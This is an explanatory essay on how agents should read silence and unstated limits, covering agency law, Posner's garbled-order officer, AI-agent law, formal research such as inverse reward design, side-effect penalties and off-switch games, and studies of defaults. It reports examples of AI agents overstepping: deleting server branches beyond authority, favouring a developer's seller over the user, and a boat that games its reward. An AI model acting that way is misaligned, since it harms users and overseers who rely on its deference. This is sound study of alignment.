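The counterargument is that section 47 applies only where the instructions make no provision, and a spending limit is a provision. A court would have to decide whether the principal meant "this shouldn't cost more than $100" or "never spend more than $100 without me". People often set limits because they don't fully trust an agent's judgement, and a limit doesn't protect them if the agent may exceed it whenever it thinks it should. Even an agent with a strong case for overspending should expect to have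 to defend the decision afterwards.

According to the American Law Institute, actual authority also ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. For example, if the principal expressly allowed the agent to spend $95 on a delivery tomorrow morning, and the agent then learns that the recipient's office will be closed, the agent should not spend the money, even though the principal has said nothing since.

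If something the principal said or did reasonably led the courier to believe that the agent could order the $150 service, the agent had what lawyers call apparent authority. The principal then owes the courier the full price and has to recover the $50 from the agent. A private limit on an agent's spending may therefore not protect the principal against outsiders.

### Silence after the act

Suppose the agent spends the $150, sends the principal a receipt and hears nothing back. A principal can ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, and the act then counts as authorised from the start. Under the current Restatement, a principal can ratify through conduct that reasonably suggests consent, which can include failing to object. But the principal must have known the material facts. A receipt for "courier, $150" would probably meet this condition if the principal read it, though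 a line for "postage" in a monthly total would not.

Principals may also want to approve only the part of an agent's work that suits them. In a case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent exceeded her express instructions in buying a farm and then agreed to sell part of the land. Her principal kept the farm but rejected the sale. The trial court thought it inequitable to let him do both, and on appeal he denied having ratified the sale. A principal generally cannot ratify only part of a single transaction, so such disputes depend largely on whether the two deals form one transaction.

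Silence can also create duties to outsiders. If a man orders timber on a neighbour's account without permission, and the neighbour learns that the merchant believes the order is genuine, the neighbour should take reasonable steps to correct the mistake. Under the Restatement, a neighbour who keeps quiet is liable if the merchant justifiably relies on the mistake and suffers a loss as a result.

American contract law starts from the same rule as the UNIDROIT principles, that silence does not by itself accept an offer. Section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) lists narrow exceptions:

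- The recipient takes the benefit of services, having had a reasonable chance to reject them and reason to know that the provider expected payment. A homeowner who watches a painter paint the fence all afternoon may have to pay.
- The person making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and the recipient stays silent intending to accept.
- Past dealings, or something else, make it reasonable to expect the recipient to announce a refusal.

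In the Massachusetts case *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Company* (1893), a supplier sent eelskins to a whip maker that had accepted and paid for several earlier batches. The company kept the new skins for months without responding and had to pay for them.

Diplomats use silence to make decisions. Under a silence procedure, an official circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft takes effect unless a member state objects by then. NATO has long worked this way. The UN General Assembly adopted the procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic prevented it from meeting normally, and allowed at least 72 hours for objections. That June, Britain objected on behalf of six countries to the phrase "shared vision of a common future" in a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, because it resembled a Chinese government slogan. The negotiators changed the wording. A state may dislike a text but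 prefer not to block it, so silence is more reliable evidence of what states will tolerate than of what they support.

In all these practices, silence has an effect when the silent party has notice of what others have done or propose to do, has a real chance to object, and would be expected to object if they minded. That expectation may come from an agreed procedure, past dealings or an obvious interest in refusing. Each condition raises the chance that someone who objected would have said so. The second exception in section 69 also requires that the recipient intend to accept.

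If a user reads a coding agent's report of which branches it deleted from the server and keeps working with the agent for a week, the user has arguably ratified the deletions, though a colleague who never saw the report has not.

### Posner's officer

In *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution* (1986), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, considered what to do when a command is unclear and nobody can clarify it. He imagines a platoon commander whose attack runs into an unexpected enemy pillbox. The officer can go straight at it or bypass it to the left, and he radios his company commander for instructions. He hears "Go", but the rest is garbled and he can't get through again.

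Posner thinks it would be irresponsible for the officer to do nothing. The company commander evidently wanted the platoon to get past the pillbox, and would rather have the officer choose a route than let the attack fail. The officer should ask what the commander would have wanted him to do if communications broke down. Judges should ask the same about legislators when a statute is unclear, because they usually can't ask the legislature to explain it.

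Posner contrasts this with Judge Frank Easterbrook's proposal that courts treat a statute as inapplicable unless it expressly addresses the matter or leaves judges to develop the law. This resembles a restrictive default. Posner objects that a statute would then cover only what its drafters foresaw, and that much legislation would be obsolete within a few years.

The word "Go" matters less in the example than it seems to, because it could have been the beginning of "Go back". The officer can rule that out only because he is in the middle of an attack that his superiors want to succeed. If he had been guarding a bridge, the same fragment would have been much harder to interpret. He has also tried to reach his commander, and waiting would do serious harm, so his case resembles the emergencies covered by section 47. It gives little support to an agent that could have asked or waited.

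Posner argues that an officer who can't decode an order is still bound by army doctrine, and that a lieutenant doesn't get to decide how the army fights. Similarly, a judge asked to imagine what the legislature wanted must try to carry out its policies, even if he dislikes them. This is Posner's reply to the objection that officers and judges in this position will do whatever they think best. He says the judge's task takes creativity, but the kind needed to imagine how someone else would have acted if they had also known what the judge knows.

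This reply works best where there is plenty of doctrine. Posner gives a harder example. When only men could vote, several American states passed laws that drew jurors from eligible voters. After women gained the vote, courts had to decide whether they could also serve on juries. The legislators had not intended women to serve, but they may not have meant to exclude them permanently either. Posner thinks they probably just wanted to tie jury eligibility to voting eligibility, though he calls this argument no more than plausible. A Pennsylvania court allowed women to serve, while courts in Illinois and Massachusetts did not. The judges may have filled the gap with their own views, but honest disagreement about what the legislators intended could have produced the same split.

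Posner later moved some way towards the approach criticised in the objection. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), he suggested that when someone invokes a statute, it may be best to estimate whether granting their request would have good consequences overall. He still thought that a discernible legislative purpose should normally settle the case. But a judge who can't find one is relying on a personal view of what is good, and an agent in that position should at least tell the principal so.

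Posner also thought that courts should leave some omissions unfilled. A federal statute allowed families to sue over deaths on the high seas, and in 1970 the Supreme Court relied on it to allow such suits in coastal waters too. Posner complained that the court had in effect deleted the word "High". If courts ignore the limits in a statute, legislators who want only a limited law may refuse to pass any law. Users have a similar reason to delegate less to an agent that treats their limits as optional.

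### Can agency law govern AI agents?

Computer scientist Riedl and legal scholar Desai see a close parallel between implied authority and value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values that nobody has fully specified. They mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A request for eggs normally implies "at the best cost", but during a bird flu outbreak the agent has to weigh a high price against not buying eggs. Training a model to follow instructions better also improves its ability to infer what a user left out, so they expect overtly harmful accidents to become less likely.

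Some think current training of AI agents neglects loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for under $500, and an agent finds it for $425 and $450 but buys it at the higher price because its developer has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within the limit, and the user may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the user's silence about whose interests should come first would be no defence.

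Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the goods, the customers or the acceptable marketing methods. Under agency law, a human agent would have to interpret the request reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, and use any discretion for the principal's benefit. Kolt suggests applying the same duty of loyalty to AI agents, and training them to be uncertain about their principal's goals so that they ask more often.

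The main legal difficulty is that agency doctrine was written for people. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent, and its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt writes that Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared such programs in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Other critics argued that software only follows its programmers' instructions, without exercising judgement. Kolt replies that this no longer fits AI agents, because they can plan, withhold information and deceive.

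That reply shows that agents now make the kind of choices agency law was designed to control, but not that the law can control them. Riedl and Desai themselves warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent, because software doesn't face the same penalties, a point Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also recognised. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. The duties to disclose and to ask also depend on what an agent "knows" or "should know", which is unclear for an AI agent.

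Courts could avoid part of this problem by applying an objective standard. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can hold AI agents to such standards without finding that they have intentions. A court could ask whether a competent human with the same information would have recognised that "clean up old branches" might or might not include the server. If so, the court could treat the deletion as unauthorised, regardless of what happened inside the program.

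If the law treated an AI agent as its user's instrument, someone would still have to pay for its mistakes. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. In that case, the company using the software had misled a customer. When an agent instead misreads its own user, treating it as an instrument could leave the loss with the user, even where a human agent would have had to pay for failing to ask. In Leahy's case, the firm that employed the broker bore the loss, so it had a reason to make its brokers telephone. The developer of a coding agent would have a similar reason only if courts or contracts made it pay for deletions that its agent should have asked about.

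## Formal models of artificial agents with unstated preferences

A court can decide after a loss that an agent should have realised its instructions were unclear, but a developer has to build that judgement in beforehand, in a form a program can calculate. Computer scientists have proposed several methods for this since 2017. Most start from a reward function, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared to an incomplete contract, and specify what the agent should assume about anything the function leaves out. The researchers tested their methods mainly on gridworlds, which are simulated maps made of squares, so the results are better evidence of how each method works than of how well it would serve a real user.

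### Caution on unfamiliar ground

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. If the robot meets lava and takes the function literally, it may drive straight through.

They propose that the robot treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular function if it produces behaviour she would like in the situations she designed it for. The robot then takes four steps:

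1. It lists objectives that Alice might really have.
2. For each objective, it estimates how likely she would have been to write this function, given the maps she had in mind.
3. It uses Bayes' theorem to work out how likely each objective is.
4. It chooses the route with the best result under the least favourable of the objectives that remain plausible.

Alice designed the robot's reward function using maps with no lava, so she would have written the same function whether she hated lava or didn't care about it. Her silence about lava therefore doesn't show which is true. If her maps had included lava, her silence would have counted as permission, because a designer who minded would have seen the robot drive through it and added a penalty.

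Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 and each move subtracts 1. The direct route crosses lava and takes four moves, while a detour takes six and is worth 4. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth −10, 0 or 5 to Alice, so the direct route is worth −4, 6 or 11. The average is 4.3, which is more than 4, so a robot that maximised the average would cross the lava. The fourth step of the procedure prevents this by comparing the worst results, which are −4 for the direct route and 4 for the detour.

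Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot's behaviour also depends on the reference point it compares each route with. If that is its starting position, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. In their tests, comparing routes with typical behaviour on the training map worked best, probably because the new maps were similar. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the same choice of reference points.

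In simple tests, where the robot could detect each type of terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava. It did worse when its software first classified every square as grass, dirt or target. Those labels made it harder for the robot to find objectives that fitted the designer's function and to judge how uncertain to be about them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the original assumption about the designer, but notes that her true objective need not be one of the functions she could have written.

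For a typed command, whatever the user had in mind corresponds to Alice's maps. If they were looking at a list of local branches, "clean up old branches" is good evidence of what they want done with those branches, but poor evidence of what they want done with branches on the server. An agent often can't tell what the user was looking at.

### An intact vase

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for evidence of unstated preferences in the agent's surroundings. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. People have been using the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so they have probably been careful around it.

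The program assumes that Alice acted in the room for a fixed number of steps before the robot arrived, and that she usually chose actions that suited her preferences. For each set of preferences she might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have left the room as it is now. It then finds the preferences that best explain the room's current state and combines them with the stated task.

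Suppose Alice crosses the room by one of three equally short paths, one of which would break the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a two-thirds chance of surviving each crossing, whereas it always survives if she does. A robot that starts with even odds that she cares should raise that probability to 60% after she crosses once without breaking the vase, and to 98% after ten such crossings.

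An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if she would probably have broken it had she not cared. Silence is likewise informative only if someone who objected would probably have spoken. In one test, the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, so it would have survived whether she cared or not. The program therefore learned nothing from it, and the robot walked through the vase and broke it.

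The same reasoning applies to branches. If a team reviews the server's list every month and deletes what it doesn't need, a branch that has survived for three years is probably there for a reason. Its survival is no evidence that anyone wants it if nobody looks at the list.

The program can also infer tasks that nobody has set. When the robot found two apples in a basket near some trees, it harvested more without being instructed to. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given. The inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving things as they are, while almost any task requires a change. For example, a user who wants old branches deleted has left them there until now, so the program may infer that the user wants to keep them.

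Some preferences leave no trace of human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the program would not infer that they want to keep it.

The original program also needed hand-picked features, such as the number of broken vases, and a complete model of how actions change the room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the hand-picked features with learned ones and simulates backwards from what the agent observes. It still concludes that this evidence "cannot completely replace reward supervision".

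### Making inaction the default

An agent can also avoid unwanted changes without inferring anyone's preferences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for changing the world:

Total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is the state of the world that the agent compares its results with, and β sets how heavily deviations from it are penalized. Suppose the extra time needed to walk around a vase lowers the agent's reward by 1, while breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 5. The agent will walk around it. But it will still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50, even if breaking them also incurs a penalty of 5. The penalty therefore works as a restrictive default that a sufficiently valuable task can override.

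The obvious baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, can lead the agent to prevent changes that other people make. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Similarly, a coding agent might try to stop a colleague from deleting their own branch.

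Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the sushi, but it may undo its own work. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

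Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this baseline, the agent left the sushi alone and kept the vase off the belt. The comparison also has to include later effects, because putting a vase on a moving belt does no harm until the vase reaches the end.

But doing nothing can cause harm. If an agent driving on a winding road stops acting at any point, the car will crash. Compared with that baseline, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. The same problem arises with the folder that a program will wipe at midnight. An agent that damages the files at eleven may incur little or no penalty, even if the user was planning to rescue them.

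The size of the change matters as well as the baseline. A penalty that depends only on whether the agent could restore the baseline is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states of the world the agent's actions have made unreachable. In their tests, an agent with this penalty pushed a box to a place where the box could still be moved, rather than into a corner.

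Shah and colleagues object that penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings also discourages changes people want. In their example, a toy train stops unless somebody replaces its battery. One of the two spare batteries is gone and the train is still running, so someone has evidently replaced the battery. Their program inferred that this person wanted the train to keep running, and the robot delivered the last battery to the train. Agents with penalties let the train stop when their task didn't mention it, because using up a battery counted as damage.

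*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) adds two approaches that involve the user more. The agent can learn from the user's feedback, or the user can change the agent's surroundings so that it can do less damage. For example, a software team could set the server to refuse deletions of important branches.

### Asking only about what matters

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, combine the restrictive default with questions to the user. Their agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure it may change. It leaves the unsure ones alone until the user says it may change them.

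The agent first works out which questions could affect its plan. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch quickly. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind any of this. It doesn't ask about one other box, because no sensible route would require moving it.

Suppose the useful routes are these, with invented times:

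| Route | Minutes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 5 | Carpet |
| Through the door, moving a box | 8 | Door and box |
| Through the door, around the boxes | 12 | Door |
| The long way round | 20 | Nothing in doubt |

If the robot may ask about only one thing, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. Regret here is the extra time the robot takes because it didn't ask a better question. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, but the user would have allowed it to open the door, it takes 20 minutes instead of 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the door and the answer is no, but the carpet was fine, its regret is 15. Asking about the box could also lead to a regret of 15. The robot therefore asks about the carpet.

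Unlike the earlier calculation for deciding whether to ask, the minimax rule does not require the agent to estimate how likely the user is to object. This is useful when the agent has no basis for an estimate, but when it has one, the rule wastes that information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user would allow the robot on the carpet and a 90% chance that they would let it open the door. The minimax rule has the robot ask about the carpet, even though that saves 1.5 minutes on average and asking about the door saves 7.2.

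Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their program chose questions as good as those found by checking every possibility, and took less computing time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

Their robot always had at least one safe route. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), they consider an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible.

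### Paying for messages

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, an agent is considering an action on a person's behalf. It can act at once, do nothing or defer to the person, who then either lets it act or switches it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a first step in which the person sends the agent a message about some of their preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes they like better. The paper also covers the case where messages are costly.

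Let x be the value of the action to the person and o the value of leaving things as they are. Let ℓ be the length of the person's message and γ the cost of each unit of length. The agent wants what is best for the person, so both receive the same payoffs:

| Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Act | x − γℓ |
| Do nothing | o − γℓ |
| Defer | x or o, depending on the person's choice, − γ(ℓ + 1) |

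The person has already paid γℓ, so that cost doesn't affect the agent's choice. Deferring costs one more γ, because it takes further communication.

An agent that is certain of the person's preferences already knows whether x or o is greater. If it defers, at best the person picks the option the agent would have chosen anyway and is worse off by γ. For example, if x is 5, o is 0, γ is 0.5 and the message had a length of 3, acting is worth 3.5 and deferring is worth at most 3. When γ is 0 and the person never makes mistakes, acting and deferring are equally good, so even a tiny γ is enough to stop an agent that is certain from deferring.

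An uncertain agent may still defer, because the person can stop it from making a mistake. It should defer if the expected benefit is at least γ, the same test used earlier for deciding whether to ask.

In this game, an agent with no uncertainty knows the person's preferences. But the reasoning depends only on the agent's certainty, so an agent that was certain but wrong would not defer either. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which messages were free but people sometimes chose inconsistently. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

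They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages to the agent. This is easier for a developer, who can train an agent without counting questions against it, than for a user, who still has to read them. If the agent ignored that burden, it could ask about every branch. It seems better to take the burden into account and make sure the agent remains uncertain when it should.

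### A pause as a signal

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has code to do the job, which works on only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

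| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is for a crash, while the −1 is for code that fails without doing much damage.

If the agent always defers, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average payoff of running the code is −1, and a user with version 2.0 should approve, because the average is 2. Over all four combinations, the average payoff of always deferring is 1.

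The user and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and defers to the user only when the code is modern. When asked, users with version 1.0 still refuse and those with version 2.0 still approve. The average payoff rises to 7/4 because legacy code now runs on version 1.0 as well. This is the highest average payoff they can reach without communicating, even though the agent sometimes runs code that fails.

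Under this arrangement, a user who knows how the agent behaves can also tell from its request for approval that the code is modern.

If the agent could tell the user which code it had, it could always defer, and the average payoff would rise to 2. It would only need to send a message when the code was legacy, because the user could then take silence to mean modern code. The agent would send this message half the time, so messaging is worthwhile if each message lowers the payoff by less than 0.5. Above that, the pair do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking.

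Giving people more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the agent always deferred when users could see only the first digit of the version number. When they could see the whole number, the best arrangement was for the agent to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3, although users had less control. Garber and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that an agent will defer more under an arrangement that produces better results.

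These results assume that giving feedback doesn't lower the payoff and that both sides know the rules of the game. Real users may not know what a request for approval means. This does no harm in the original example, where users should make the same choice either way. But suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 had a payoff of −7. The agent should then discard legacy code and defer to the user when the code is modern. If users with version 2.0 understand this, they will approve, and the overall average payoff will be 5/4. If they don't, they will expect an average of −1 from approving and refuse, and the overall payoff will fall to 0.

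### When the model of people is wrong

Each of these methods relies on assumptions about how people choose what to say or do, though some rely on them more than others.

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward function works well in the situations she had in mind. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it therefore gives no protection when the function is wrong for those situations too. For example, OpenAI's racing boat learned to go in circles in the game it was trained on, and an agent using inverse reward design would take the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume a fairly simple pattern of mistakes, but real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

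The vase method assumes that the robot knows roughly how long people have been acting in the room. If Alice has crossed it once but the robot assumes ten crossings, it will be 98% sure that she cares about the vase when it should be 60% sure. This mistake only makes the robot more careful. But if it assumes that she had 100 steps to collect two apples, it will conclude that she doesn't much want apples. In the tests, overestimating the time did little to impair the robot's learning of what not to do, but made it worse at inferring tasks.

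An agent can sometimes do better by assuming less. When the program was not given Alice's starting position, it considered histories in which she would have passed the distant vase, and the robot then avoided the vase.

Penalties for side effects depend least on a model of people, because the agent infers nothing from their silence. But they require people to state the changes they want, or at least to set a task valuable enough to outweigh the penalty, and the toy train stopped because nobody had done either.

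The agent that asks questions doesn't treat silence as evidence either, but it relies on correct answers. If a user approves a request without reading it, the agent may then treat a feature it was leaving alone as free to change. Zhang and colleagues' method also assumes that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about another. A person told "don't touch that box, it's full of glasses" would be more careful with the box next to it.

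Even a good model of how people speak is not enough if the agent can't represent what they want. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) simulate an autonomous ship that encounters a man-overboard emergency while under urgent orders to return to base. A program that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning sometimes headed for base after it had spotted the sailor. Most people would consider it a duty to rescue someone they had already seen. An agent that scores only rescues and returns could not learn this duty, however well it interpreted its orders.

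People may also have no settled preference for the agent to discover. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider people who must choose between two options they can't compare. Someone might choose to keep an old branch on Monday and to delete it on Tuesday. An agent that assumes everyone has a definite preference will treat one of these answers as a mistake. In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes, so it may stop asking a user who was merely undecided. Letting users answer "I can't choose" would help the agent distinguish indecision from mistakes.

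## Studies of people: silence, defaults and predicted wishes

An agent that treats silence as evidence needs some idea of how people behave when doing nothing decides the outcome. Governments and employers have registered millions of people as organ donors or enrolled them in pension plans unless they objected.

### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. One group started as organ non-donors and could opt in, another started as donors and could opt out, and a third had to choose with no default. Changing status took one click. Under opt-in, 42% were donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% under forced choice.

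These figures give a rough measure of how much could be inferred about people's wishes from their silence. This assumes that the forced choice shows what all three groups wanted, so 79 in every 100 people were willing to donate, and that nobody switched away from the status they wanted.

| Rule | Left their status alone (per 100) | Of these, willing to donate | Silence matched the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
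| Opt-in | 58 | 37 | 36% |
| Opt-out | 82 | 79 | 96% |

Silence was excellent evidence of willingness under opt-out but poor evidence of refusal under opt-in, where only about half of the willing people spoke up. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Everyone had read the question, so nobody stayed silent because the issue hadn't occurred to them. The experiment is therefore more relevant to an agent that announces a plan than to one that receives a four-word command.

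Johnson and Goldstein also compared rates of consent to organ donation in European countries. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% had consented. In Austria, where they had to opt out, the figure was 99.98%. The four opt-in countries ranged from 4% to 28%, and the seven opt-out countries from 86% to nearly 100%. Countries differ in many ways, but Austrians and Germans are unlikely to differ this much in their attitudes to donation, so the rates mostly reflected the legal default.

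The gap in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for factors such as religion and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out countries had about 16% more donors per million people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default?* notes that many registered people can't donate, for example because they die outside a hospital. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

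Families also usually make the final decision, and an explicit yes may influence them more than silence. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where people register by opting in. Among medically suitable patients, hospitals recovered organs 32 to 44 percentage points more often from those who had registered. Some of that difference probably reflects families who would have agreed anyway.

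Pensions offer a cleaner comparison because the rule changed within one company. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American employer that had required staff to sign up for its retirement plan, then began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. The plan's economic features stayed the same. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, participation among new employees more than doubled.

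Higher participation alone doesn't show that silence was misleading, since many employees may have wanted to save but never got round to the form. Better evidence is that, once enrolled, a substantial share kept both the company's default contribution rate and its default investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Some also missed part of the employer's matching contribution.

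A software company should be just as careful about settings that users never change. If most Devin users keep the thirty-second wait, that doesn't show they want an agent to start work after thirty seconds.

### Why people keep the default

In the online experiment, the default had a large effect even though switching took only one click, so the effort of switching is unlikely to explain all of it. Effort could still play a part, because thinking about one's own death takes effort however easy it is to switch.

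People may also take a default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees had treated the company's choice of fund as investment advice. A third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone who is a donor by default may feel that opting out means giving something up.

Silence means something different under each of these explanations. If people keep the default because changing it takes effort, they may have a clear wish that a quick question would reveal. If they are following a recommendation, their silence shows trust in whoever set the default, and a company that takes it as approval is partly counting its own advice as its users' opinion. If the cause is loss aversion, the default helped form the wish, and there may be no earlier wish to discover. Many people had no settled view at all. When Virginia required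 residents to answer the donation question, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed the opposite effect.

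Jachimowicz and colleagues had two assistants rate how strongly each study's design suggested that the default was a recommendation or the status quo, and how much easier it made keeping the default. Defaults worked better when they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Actual rules vary a great deal in how hard they make switching. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

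A recommendation can backfire if people distrust its source. *Does changing defaults save lives* describes a backlash in the Netherlands, where some registered donors responded to presumed consent by changing their status to non-donor.

The size of default effects is in dispute. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that selective publication had inflated their average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, examined nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented. Their correction cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category closest to defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether any effect remained. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Goldstein, were similarly doubtful in *No reason to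 expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Averages over such different interventions can't show that defaults have no effect. Chandrashekar and Hanne (2020) repeated the organ donation experiment as part of a project with 1,920 participants and found the same pattern, though weaker. They could not reproduce a related finding about consent to receive health information. A developer should therefore expect a default to matter but can't use the 27-point figure as a forecast.

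Chandrashekar and Hanne also told some participants that their choice would be permanent, which made no difference to the default effect. This seems to count against the idea that people speak up when more is at stake. But the choice was imaginary, so calling it permanent did not give it more consequences.

### Guessing what a silent patient would want

When silence doesn't reveal what a person wants, someone who knows them may be able to say. Hospitals depend on this when a patient can't communicate. Most people leave no advance directive, a document stating what treatment they would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Doctors therefore ask a surrogate, usually a relative, what the patient would have decided. They call this substituted judgment,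 which is the same idea as the hypothetical instruction.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them as surrogate, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

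The finding on discussion is surprising, and there is some evidence against it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, cites research suggesting that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". If so, the talks make surrogates more confident without improving their knowledge of the other person's wishes. Couples may also talk about death at length without discussing the particular situation in the questionnaire. An agent with months of a user's messages could be similarly overconfident about what the user wants done with the server if none of those messages concerned it.

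An accuracy of 68% is also less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, and always guessing the most popular answer would usually do better. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows how misleading the percentage can be. In one scenario, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and their surrogates predicted 192 of the answers correctly. But 195 patients had said yes, so always predicting yes would have been more accurate. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused the drug.

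An agent's designer should look at the same group. If 30% of users object to deletions on the server, an agent that assumes everyone approves is right about 70% of them but wrong about everyone who objects.

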